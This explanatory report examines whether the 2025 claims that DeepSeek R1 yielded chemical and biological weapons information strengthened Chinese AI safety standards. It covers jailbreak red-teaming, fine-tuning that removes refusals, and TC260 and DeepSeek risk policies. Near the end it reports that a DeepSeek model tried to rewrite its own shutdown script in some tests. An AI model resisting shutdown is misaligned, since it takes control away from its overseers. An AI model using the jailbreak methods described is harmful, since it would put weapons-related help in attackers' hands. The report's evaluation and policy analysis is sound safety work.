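# Did the DeepSeek weapons-safety controversy of 2025 strengthen calls for Chinese standards on catastrophic misuse?

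## What was DeepSeek R1 accused of in early 2025, and what had been tested?

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. It scored close to o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, on tests of mathematics, coding and science, and DeepSeek had reportedly spent only about $6 million on training R1. American technology shares fell sharply. Within three weeks, the chief executive of a rival American company and at least two security firms had said that DeepSeek's models gave out information about biological or chemical weapons that other models mostly withheld.

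The accusation concerns CBRN misuse, the use of an AI model to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Chinese rules at issue come mostly from TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which drafts many of the country's AI safety standards under the guidance of the internet regulator.

R1 is also an open-weight model. DeepSeek published its weights, the trained parameters that determine how it answers, so anyone can download, run and alter it, and DeepSeek can no longer control or recall it. The full model has 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek also released much smaller versions, some of which run on an ordinary computer. Downloads of the company's models from sharing sites grew by nearly 1,000% in the months after R1 came out, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by NIST,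 the US standards agency. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

### Refusal and uplift

Testers measure refusal by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it declines to answer. They often add a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse.

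Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available sources, such as a search engine or a textbook. To measure it directly, researchers have to give the same task to people with and without the model. That is slow and expensive, so testers mostly measure capability instead, by giving the model biology or chemistry problems and comparing its score with experts' scores.

A model's refusal rate doesn't measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to someone's ability to cause harm. A model that refuses nothing provides no uplift if its answers are wrong or the same facts are in any library. An open-weight model may still be dangerous even if it refuses every unsafe request, because someone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this to the company's own open-weight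 model, gpt-oss, with some extra training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and its general ability held up. They object that published refusal rates describe the model as its developer released it, when a determined attacker would use a modified version.

A refusal test on an open-weight model mainly measures what an unskilled person can get by asking. That matters because a chatbot's help might make the most difference to unskilled people, but the test doesn't measure how useful that help is.

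### Amodei's statement

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with DeepSeek. In early February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that Anthropic had run its national security evaluations on DeepSeek's models. These evaluations test whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that is not on Google and not easy to find in textbooks. He said the DeepSeek model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information".

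He immediately added that he did not think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", but he thought models might be later that year or the next.

The evaluations, as Amodei described them, test for something close to uplift, meaning knowledge that a person could not easily get elsewhere, but the result he reported is about refusal. He did not say how much hard-to-find information the model had produced, or whether it was correct. He also did not say which model version was tested. The conversation was about R1, but DeepSeek had released another strong model, V3, only weeks before. He did not give the number of questions, the scores or the names of the models that had done better. His statement is quite believable as a report of weak refusals, but nobody outside Anthropic could check it.

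Most of the interview was about computer chips. Amodei had just published an essay on DeepSeek and export controls, and he wanted the controls widened to cover the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. He argued that a lead of up to two years would give American companies some time to make their own models safe. He asked DeepSeek to take the risks seriously and said he would be happy to see it copy Anthropic's safety methods. He asked nothing of Chinese regulators or standards bodies. When Schneider asked about rules that might bind both sides, Amodei was doubtful. He said one law can cover all the Western companies, but the United States and China live in something like a "Hobbesian international anarchy". He said treaties or shared goals might make things 10% safer, and that he would accept that improvement.

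He also did not blame open weights. He called their availability mostly "a red herring", though he was talking about commercial competition. On security, he thought the difference between open and closed models was "overblown" for some purposes, because what matters most is how powerful the model is. He did not want China to get a very powerful model, whether by theft or by release, but a weak one did not worry him. The interview therefore gives little support to a case for Chinese standards or against open weights.

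### The tests by Enkrypt AI and Cisco

The best-known number on weapons came from Enkrypt AI, a Boston security company. Its press release of 31 January, *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), claimed that R1 was 3.5 times more likely to produce CBRN content than either o1 or Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from the year before. The firm had red-teamed R1, deliberately attacking it to find its faults, with separate sets of tests for bias, harmful content, toxic language, insecure code and CBRN. It compared R1 with o1, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

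Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) describes the method for its CBRN tests in one sentence. The testers sent R1 malicious queries about chemistry, biology and cybersecurity and assessed its answers. That description omits radiological and nuclear weapons and includes cybersecurity, which is not part of CBRN. The firm was looking for "graduate level" content, a standard of difficulty that much harmless science would meet.

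R1 produced such content in 13% of the attacks, which Enkrypt AI rated a high risk. Its ratios imply rates of about 4% for o1 and Claude 3 Opus and 6% or 7% for GPT-4o. R1 therefore did not produce the content in roughly seven out of eight attacks, which seems inconsistent with Amodei's "no blocks whatsoever", even allowing for different questions.

The text of the report doesn't say how many CBRN queries the testers sent, and a ratio of 3.5 means little without that number. If they sent 30, then 13% against 4% is about four answers against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same percentages from a thousand queries would be strong evidence of a real difference.

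The one CBRN answer that Enkrypt AI printed explains how mustard gas damages DNA. In its press release, the firm called this "a clear biosecurity threat". Toxicologists and doctors need the same knowledge, and the answer contains no instructions for making, obtaining or spreading the gas. The firm did not print what o1, GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus answered to the same question. If this was among the worst things R1 wrote, the 13% is less alarming than it sounds, but outsiders cannot tell whether the firm held worse material back out of caution. Enkrypt AI sells red-teaming and guardrails for AI systems, and its chief executive used the release to recommend guardrails and continuous monitoring.

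Cisco, the network equipment company, published its own test around the same time. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security firm Cisco had bought, drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours. They ran an automatic jailbreaking program against each model and measured the share of behaviours for which it found a working jailbreak, using software to detect refusals and people to check. The program succeeded on all 50 against R1. The assessment cost less than 50 dollars.

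Other models did better, though some only slightly. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a figure of 26% for o1 and 36% to 96% for the remaining models. Futurism pointed out that the model at 96% was Meta's Llama 3.1, which on a 50-prompt test is a difference of two prompts from R1's result. Llama 3.1, a widely used American open-weight model, had caused no comparable alarm.

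Some of the 50 prompts almost certainly concerned weapons. Cisco's description mentions cybercrime, misinformation, illegal activities and general harm, but SecurityWeek lists chemical weapons among HarmBench's seven categories. Even if that category held only 40 of the 400 behaviours, a random draw of 50 would miss it less than 1% of the time. Fortune (2025) also reported "recipes for chemical concoctions" among R1's answers. R1 failed on every prompt, including those about weapons, though there were probably only a handful of these. The researchers counted an affirmative answer as a success for the attacker, whether or not a recipe it gave would work.

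Cisco went further and suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but the test could not show that. Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly, so it is at least as likely that DeepSeek had put little work into refusals. Cisco also had a commercial interest. It noted that its testing method resembled the one in its AI Defense product, and it advised businesses to use third-party guardrails.

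### Later tests of refusal

Later testers mostly confirmed that DeepSeek's refusals were weak. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, reported on three DeepSeek models: the original R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. NIST described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 is unlikely to have done better. The test measured refusals, and the announcement gives no separate result for weapons. The gap is consistent with Cisco's result and is hard to attribute to political bias, although the announcement is partly political and quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

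A developer can release an open-weight model with firm refusals, even if others can then remove them, so open weights alone do not explain the gap. Wallace and colleagues reported that the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's bioweapons question sets because it always refused.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, gives a less lopsided picture. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025, covers 15 Chinese and Western developers and combines measures of capability and refusal into a risk index. DeepSeek's index for both biological and chemical risks spiked and then declined over the year, as did those of two other Chinese model families, Qwen and MiniMax. The indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. On refusals alone, though, DeepSeek's weakness in early 2025 was real but fairly common, since most of the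 industry did poorly. In one benchmark of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than four-fifths of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than one-fifth.

Concordia AI has since published two updates on the field as a whole. In May 2026, it reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving. In August, it reported that risk indices were several times higher than before and that several models had passed a key threshold.

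DeepSeek's models had changed by then. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct CBRN request in its tests, so "no blocks whatsoever" would be wrong as a description of V4. However, the model's safeguards failed almost completely under jailbreaks.

Even that may be too generous. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, compared a model from another Chinese company with several others, including DeepSeek V4. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, and the other Chinese models, including V4, answered them more often still. The two results on V4 can both be right, because a "sensitive" question need not be openly harmful, and because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers while Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's online service. CAISI's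 benchmark measured whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were accurate. CAISI added that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards regardless.

### Later tests of capability

None of this settles whether the answers would help anyone build a weapon. The most useful evidence on that comes from an August 2025 OpenAI study by Wallace and colleagues. It was designed to measure capability rather than refusal, so when a model refused, the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get an answer. They compared three Chinese open-weight models, including R1-0528, with gpt-oss, both before and after training gpt-oss to be as dangerous in biology as they could make it.

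The tests covered written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, and spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. On the written questions, any difference between R1-0528 and the maximally trained gpt-oss was within the noise. R1-0528 scored slightly lower on one test of laboratory mistakes and clearly lower on another, which used procedures experts had written from their own lab work. In separate tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, R1-0528 with web browsing scored about 3 to 5 points lower than the maximally trained gpt-oss. Even that version of gpt-oss was worse than human experts at debugging laboratory procedures, and it scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on nearly every internal biology test.

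OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. If R1-0528 was weaker than o3, Amodei's remark that current models were not literally dangerous is fairly well supported in DeepSeek's case. The researchers had an interest in the outcome, since they were helping OpenAI decide whether to release gpt-oss and wanted to know if it added much to what was already public. If anything, that gave them a reason to find DeepSeek's model capable. The larger weakness is that they gave the Chinese models no special training, so they underestimated what a skilled attacker could get from those models. Their results also cover the May update but not the original R1.

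Amodei's forecast has also held up. In July 2025 OpenAI began to treat one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put its general capabilities about eight months behind the American frontier, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released within weeks of ChatGPT Agent. If skill in biology keeps pace with general ability, V4 is somewhere near the level at which OpenAI began treating its own products as High capability. However, CAISI's evaluation of V4 included no weapons tests, and none of the 2025 and 2026 tests of DeepSeek's models described here compared what people could do with and without the model.

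## What did China's AI standards say about weapons misuse before the accusations?

TC260 had written about AI and weapons at least twice before DeepSeek released R1. In February 2024 it told companies to watch for people using generative AI to create biological or chemical weapons. In September 2024 it published a fuller warning that also covered nuclear weapons and missiles. The warning included no method for testing for the risk and no instructions for handling a model that failed.

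### TC260 and its documents

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but its AI work comes under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Its drafting groups are large and include companies that will have to follow the rules. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and Zhipu AI all helped write the February 2024 text, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The CAC has been slow to add binding law since its first rules on generative AI. The newsletter Geopolitechs argues in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that the CAC keeps its influence through TC260 instead.

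TC260's documents differ a lot in legal force. Mandatory national standards (GB) are binding, while recommended ones (GB/T) are officially voluntary. Technical documents rank below both, though TC260 may later turn them into national standards. Implementation guidelines offer practical advice, and frameworks are nonbinding lists of risks and countermeasures. Sheehan and Singer compare TC260's framework to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but they expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster.

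By January 2025, TC260 had published 12 recommended standards, one technical document and three guidelines on AI security, according to *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260 was working on eight more documents, only one of which was a mandatory standard.

A document's formal rank is a poor guide to its practical effect. The February 2024 text is only a technical document, but SESEC explains that it sets the standard for a security assessment that the CAC's binding rules on generative AI require. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a GB/T standard based on the February 2024 text. Though only recommended, it too supports the filing of AI services with regulators.

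### The February 2024 requirements

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) mentions weapons in one sentence. That sentence tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to focus on security risks, such as the use of generative AI to write malware or "create biological or chemical weapons".

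The rest is much more specific, with an appendix that lists 31 safety risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive services such as medical information. Weapons are not on the list. The nearest entries are the promotion of terrorism, threats to national security, and a catch-all for content that other laws prohibit.

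TC260 had a refusal test with a pass mark. A provider had to write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups. It then drew at least 300 of them at random, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those. To guard against excessive caution, the model could refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions it ought to answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, geography and customs.

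This test roughly resembles the ones Enkrypt AI and Cisco later ran on R1, but it has no jailbreaks and uses different questions. A provider could have put weapons questions under the catch-all, but TC260 did not require any. The assessment also covers only chapters 5 to 8 of the requirements, and the sentence on weapons is in chapter 4. A company could therefore complete the assessment without testing for weapons knowledge, and a model that answered questions about nerve agents could still pass.

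In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's research, Kwan Yee Ng noted the lack of concrete tests for these risks. Ng thought regulators could easily add them because developers already submit a safety self-assessment when they register a service. A regulator worried about biological weapons could ask developers to cover that risk in the assessment.

The requirements apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, whether through a chat window or a programming interface. They covered DeepSeek's own chatbot there, but they do not cover a copy of R1 on a laptop or on a server in another country. They affect open-weight models indirectly, because a company that builds a public service on someone else's foundation model must choose one that its developer has filed with the regulator. This gives Chinese developers a commercial reason to file. However,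 the requirements set no conditions on publishing weights, and a person trying to make a weapon does not need to run a public service.

In May 2024 TC260 published a draft, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), that would turn the requirements into a recommended national standard, which carries more authority. Its overview covers cybersecurity, data security and personal information, but drops the sentence on biological and chemical weapons. Ng also observed that the draft left out the long-term risks. A plausible reason is that a warning without a test does not fit well in a standard that companies have to show they meet.

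### Framework 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), or Framework 1.0, addressed weapons again, though the document had less force. TC260 released it in September 2024 at a forum during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. The framework sorts AI risks into types and pairs them with technical and administrative countermeasures.

The main passage on weapons is clause 3.2.2(c), which covers the misuse of "dual-use" items and technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. TC260 warned in this clause that AI could make it much easier for people without expertise to create, obtain and use missiles or nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. This description of uplift is close to OpenAI's threshold for novices. The clause also covers AI-designed cyber weapons.

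TC260 did not name radiological weapons, such as a bomb that scatters radioactive material, anywhere in the framework. It introduced its lists of weapons with "such as" or "like", so the omission probably makes little practical difference.

In clause 4.1.2(c), TC260 asked developers to select training data strictly and keep out sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This measure suits open-weight models better than any other in the framework, because whatever a model never learned is also missing from every downloaded copy. But TC260 did not define "sensitive". The term could cover the mustard gas answer that Enkrypt AI printed, as well as much ordinary toxicology. A narrow filter would leave in much of what a chemist needs. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material.

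The table at the end of TC260's framework matches the data-filtering clause, 4.1.2(c), with improper or poisoned training data and with data leaks. For the misuse of dual-use technology, it lists only the two parts of clause 4.2.2. The drafters may therefore not have seen data filtering mainly as a defence against weapons misuse.

In part (a) of that clause, TC260 called for limiting a service according to the user's actual purpose and removing features that people might abuse. In part (b), it called for better tracing of the end use of AI systems, to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. "Dual-use" and "end use" are terms from export control, where a seller of sensitive equipment checks who is buying it and why. A company that runs a chatbot can do something similar by keeping logs and closing accounts. But once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer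 cannot see the conversations or switch off features.

Some of the framework's general advice has the same problem, because a developer can't apply it to a copy on someone else's computer. TC260 wanted developers to be able to return a commercial model to an earlier version, and wanted service providers to reserve the right to cut off users who misuse a system.

Clause 3.2.1(e) comes closest to addressing open weights. TC260 warned that when people adapt a foundation model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular use), the new model inherits any security flaws. It classed this as a cyberspace risk, and its countermeasures are to protect running models against tampering and to safeguard sensitive data. The clause does not discuss deliberately removing a model's refusals, as someone who wants help with a weapon might do. Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0,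 a year later, to be the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

TC260 explicitly mentioned open source only once in Framework 1.0. In clause 5.5, on supply chain security, it recommended making AI technologies publicly available under open-source terms. Elsewhere, it complained that "certain countries" use export restrictions to disrupt the AI supply chain. Open models were presumably attractive in part because no foreign government could cut off access to them.

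TC260 gave general advice on testing, saying that developers should evaluate their models regularly, define what they are testing for, use varied data and write detailed reports. It also proposed registering AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but gave no figure. It did not describe any test for weapons knowledge, or any level of capability at which a developer should withhold a model or its weights.

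Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #17* that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks", which include biological weapons and loss of control. This slightly understates what the weapons clauses cover, since two of the measures explicitly name such weapons. Still, the framework offered little to help a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights.

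### The January 2025 draft standards system

Researchers at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which had helped draft the February 2024 requirements, suggested in a commentary that standards would be the main way of putting Framework 1.0 into practice. TC260 set out its plan for those standards in the draft AI Safety Standards System, which it opened for comment from 26 January to 21 February 2025. Enkrypt AI and Amodei made their accusations during the comment period, after TC260 had finished the draft.

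The draft maps 24 current and future standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Some of these, both approved and unfinished, cover the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. TC260 also planned new standards on loss of control, alignment, testing benchmarks, risk assessment and AI agents. One proposal, an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", would address loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists testing and evaluation as a separate category.

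None of the summaries by Concordia AI, SESEC and MLex mentions a standard on CBRN misuse. Concordia AI was looking specifically for standards on extreme risks and is unlikely to have left one out, so TC260 probably had none planned. The work on benchmarks or risk assessment could still have covered weapons. An annex to the draft also links the standards to Framework 1.0's types of risk, including the "real-world" type, which includes weapons misuse.

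Even so, TC260 had put cyber weapons and weapons of mass destruction in the same clause of Framework 1.0, and only cyber weapons seem to have got their own standards. This may be because TC260 is a cybersecurity committee, which presumably has many experts on malware but few on pathogens.

### Chinese research and calls for action before R1

Chinese researchers were developing such tests, so a lack of research does not explain why the standards left them out. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) describes SALAD-Bench, a set of safety questions from Shanghai AI Lab with a category for biological and chemical harms. Researchers at Microsoft's Asian laboratory and the University of Science and Technology of China had built a red-teaming benchmark for the misuse of AI in chemistry. In October 2024, a group led by a Zhejiang University researcher released SciSafeEval, which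 has 31,840 questions across chemistry, biology, medicine and physics and an option for adding jailbreaks. Shanghai AI Lab and Zhejiang University had both helped TC260 draft the February 2024 requirements, so TC260 had access to people who knew how to write such tests.

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets long-term policy, also called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. That December, a senior member of a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities, published an essay on what that call meant for national security. According to Concordia AI's summary, the essay recommends preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk domains such as CBRN and rejects the idea of developing first and governing later. It also describes falling behind other countries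 in AI as a security risk. The essay was a clear Chinese call for action on CBRN misuse weeks before R1 came out, but the summary mentions no proposal for a technical standard.

On 24 December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. The commitments came from the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. TC260 belongs to a different part of the government. The companies agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, red-team their models and be more open about risks.

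Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the text drew directly on the commitments that mostly Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The Chinese version adds a line on appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, but it lacks the Seoul version's central feature, a commitment to set limits for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what to do if a model crosses them. Singer suggests that such limits may have looked too restrictive when the government was trying to show that it would not overregulate AI.

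The commitments are voluntary, but CAICT followed up by asking the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the data they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies. Singer says the alliance's earlier pledges, in 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after signing the commitments. Neither Singer nor Concordia AI describes any commitment that required DeepSeek to test for weapons knowledge before publishing the weights.

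## How did DeepSeek, Chinese experts and foreign governments respond?

DeepSeek does not seem to have publicly answered the weapons accusations in February 2025. It published a general safety evaluation of R1 that September, and in December 2026 it set conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, partly because of chemical and biological risks. Chinese safety researchers were working on the same dangers, but apparently not in reply to Amodei or Enkrypt AI. Foreign governments acted against DeepSeek within weeks, citing mainly data security and chips.

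### DeepSeek's conduct in 2025

DeepSeek may have examined the risk despite its public silence. In September 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of "frontier" risks, the severe dangers that the most capable models might pose. The Post relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not comment. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown, so it may not have covered weapons, or DeepSeek may have finished it before Amodei spoke.

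Experts told DIGITIMES that Chinese companies keep quiet about risks because the authorities in Beijing are watchful about the dangers of AI and the companies want to avoid damaging market confidence. By contrast, said Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money. If the experts are right, a Chinese company that took Amodei's claim seriously might still have said nothing.

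DeepSeek also did not sign a second round of Chinese safety commitments in 2025, although it had signed the first in December 2024. Its reasons are not public, and there was no penalty for not signing.

DeepSeek published its first detailed safety evaluation in September 2025, with its paper on R1 in the journal Nature. The supplement describes tests using public sets of harmful questions and others the company wrote itself, in many languages and with jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and higher with its hosted service's filters. One of the public sets was HarmBench, which Cisco had also used, so the tests touched on weapons. They measured whether R1 refused harmful requests, rather than how capable it was of helping with them.

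In the paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning could make such plans more workable, and that further training could undo a public model's protections. DeepSeek thus conceded much of what critics had said, though not in answer to them. The journal's peer review is another likely reason for the added detail on safety.

DeepSeek's guidance for ordinary users was much less detailed. In a document explaining how its models work, the company said that understanding them would help people avoid the risks of "improper use". Such an understanding would not stop someone from deliberately misusing a model.

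### The December 2026 policy

On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks, its term for the large-scale harms that advanced general-purpose models might cause. The file had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha. Its journalists worked from copies that social media users had saved. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or may only be revising the text, so it is too early to treat it as settled practice. It is also only a company policy. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a short item in a Chinese business daily, reported that DeepSeek called it an internal framework.

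The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For chemical and biological risks, DeepSeek asks about uplift, meaning whether a model makes it easier to design, develop, acquire, release, spread or use a weapon. The four areas do not include radiological or nuclear weapons, although TC260 had named nuclear weapons in Framework 1.0.

DeepSeek approves a model separately for its hosted service (the website and API) and for download as open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Because the hosted service's filters do not come with the weights, DeepSeek requires every model it plans to publish to be tested without them in all four areas.

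That is a fairer test of an open-weight model than trying the chatbot, but it may not be hard enough. No published account of the policy mentions retraining a model to comply with harmful requests before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The evaluations cover a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and how well its safeguards work, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), from 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news portal Phoenix. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, written for the financial outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) explained that the policy uses deception to illustrate the difference between capabilities and propensities, distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. For weapons, a model's good propensities offer little reassurance once its weights are public.

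DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses the model against its red lines, applies safeguards, considers a phased release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
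| L3 | At or above the frontier | The committee approves, and the red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, documented internally |

Here, "the frontier" means the leading closed models, which people can use only through a controlled channel such as a programming interface. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek sets the tier for each area separately and ignores overall benchmark rankings. A model with unremarkable general abilities could therefore be L3 in biology and face the strictest condition.

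Relative tiers would let the most careless developer set the standard for the rest. If another company published a model with alarming knowledge of pathogens, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one as L1 without any red-line analysis. The reasoning is presumably that a weaker model adds little to what anyone can already download, which may be true of each release on its own.

Comparison with closed models is also difficult because the best American models refuse many biology questions. If DeepSeek counts refusals as wrong answers, it will underestimate the frontier models' abilities and put its own models in too high a tier, though that error would at least be a cautious one. If DeepSeek's models trail the American frontier in biology as they do in general ability, L2 will probably matter more in practice than L3.

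Both tiers depend heavily on the red lines, the levels of risk that DeepSeek should not cross. DeepSeek based these on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. 观察者网 counts five red lines across the four areas. Each depends on where a model runs, who might cause the harm and which capability would make it possible. Open weights most affect where a model runs, since it could run on anyone's computer.

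Press accounts of the policy do not mention any other framework, including TC260's. DeepSeek's wording suggests a European influence instead. "Systemic risk" is a term in the EU's AI Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the same four areas, except that its weapons category also includes radiological and nuclear weapons.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams and that the committee can invite outside experts. Some of the people who approve a release therefore have a stake in it, though DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. If the committee finds a risk unacceptable, the company can pause the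 release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability.

Outsiders will have trouble checking DeepSeek's risk assessments. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits, and it does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. It promises to state in the model card, published with each model, which risks it assessed and why it decided to release the model. A reader of the card would learn that DeepSeek considered biological weapons, but perhaps not how close the model came to the red line.

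Little connects the policy with the accusations of early 2025. It came 22 months later, and several other events were much closer in time. About a week before the policy, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. Alibaba and Tencent had recently said they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open weights. 刘 and 观察者网 both discuss the policy alongside OpenAI's November account of its risk controls and a new proposal by Amodei to limit the speed at which AI improves itself. Neither article mentions what Amodei said about DeepSeek and bioweapons in 2025.

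### Chinese experts and officials

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris. It is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that serves as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Amodei's interview took place only days before the launch, which is too little time to assemble such a network, so his remarks cannot have been the reason for it.

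In July 2025, within six months of the accusations, the association's plenary at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most prominent AI event, included warnings about CBRN misuse. This is weak evidence that the accusations prompted the warnings, because Chinese policy researchers and test designers had been writing about CBRN misuse before R1 came out.

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released the first version of their framework the same month. It covers biological and chemical threats, among others, and combines red lines with "yellow lines" that give early warning. The December 2024 commitments had no such limits. The framework is voluntary, but it gave Chinese companies a domestic model for deciding in advance when a system is too dangerous to release. DeepSeek could adopt it without appearing to give in to an American competitor, and its use of the second version is the clearest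 sign so far that the framework has had some effect.

Chinese officials responded mainly to the complaints about data. When governments began to restrict DeepSeek's app in February 2025, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China protects data privacy by law and does not require companies to collect or store data illegally. The spokesperson also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. No Chinese official seems to have answered the weapons claim, though Amodei's commercial interest would have made it easy to dismiss as self-interested.

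China's leaders have continued to support open models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into that line, because Xi turned next to risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and China's generative AI rules treat the two as equally important. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance development and security for open weights. This leaves room for a policy like DeepSeek's, which supports open weights in general but restricts them in particular cases.

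### Foreign governments

Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned DeepSeek's app in early 2025, in most cases only on government devices. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes these restrictions to national security concerns about how the app manages data. NASA and the US Navy also cited national security when they told their employees not to use the app.

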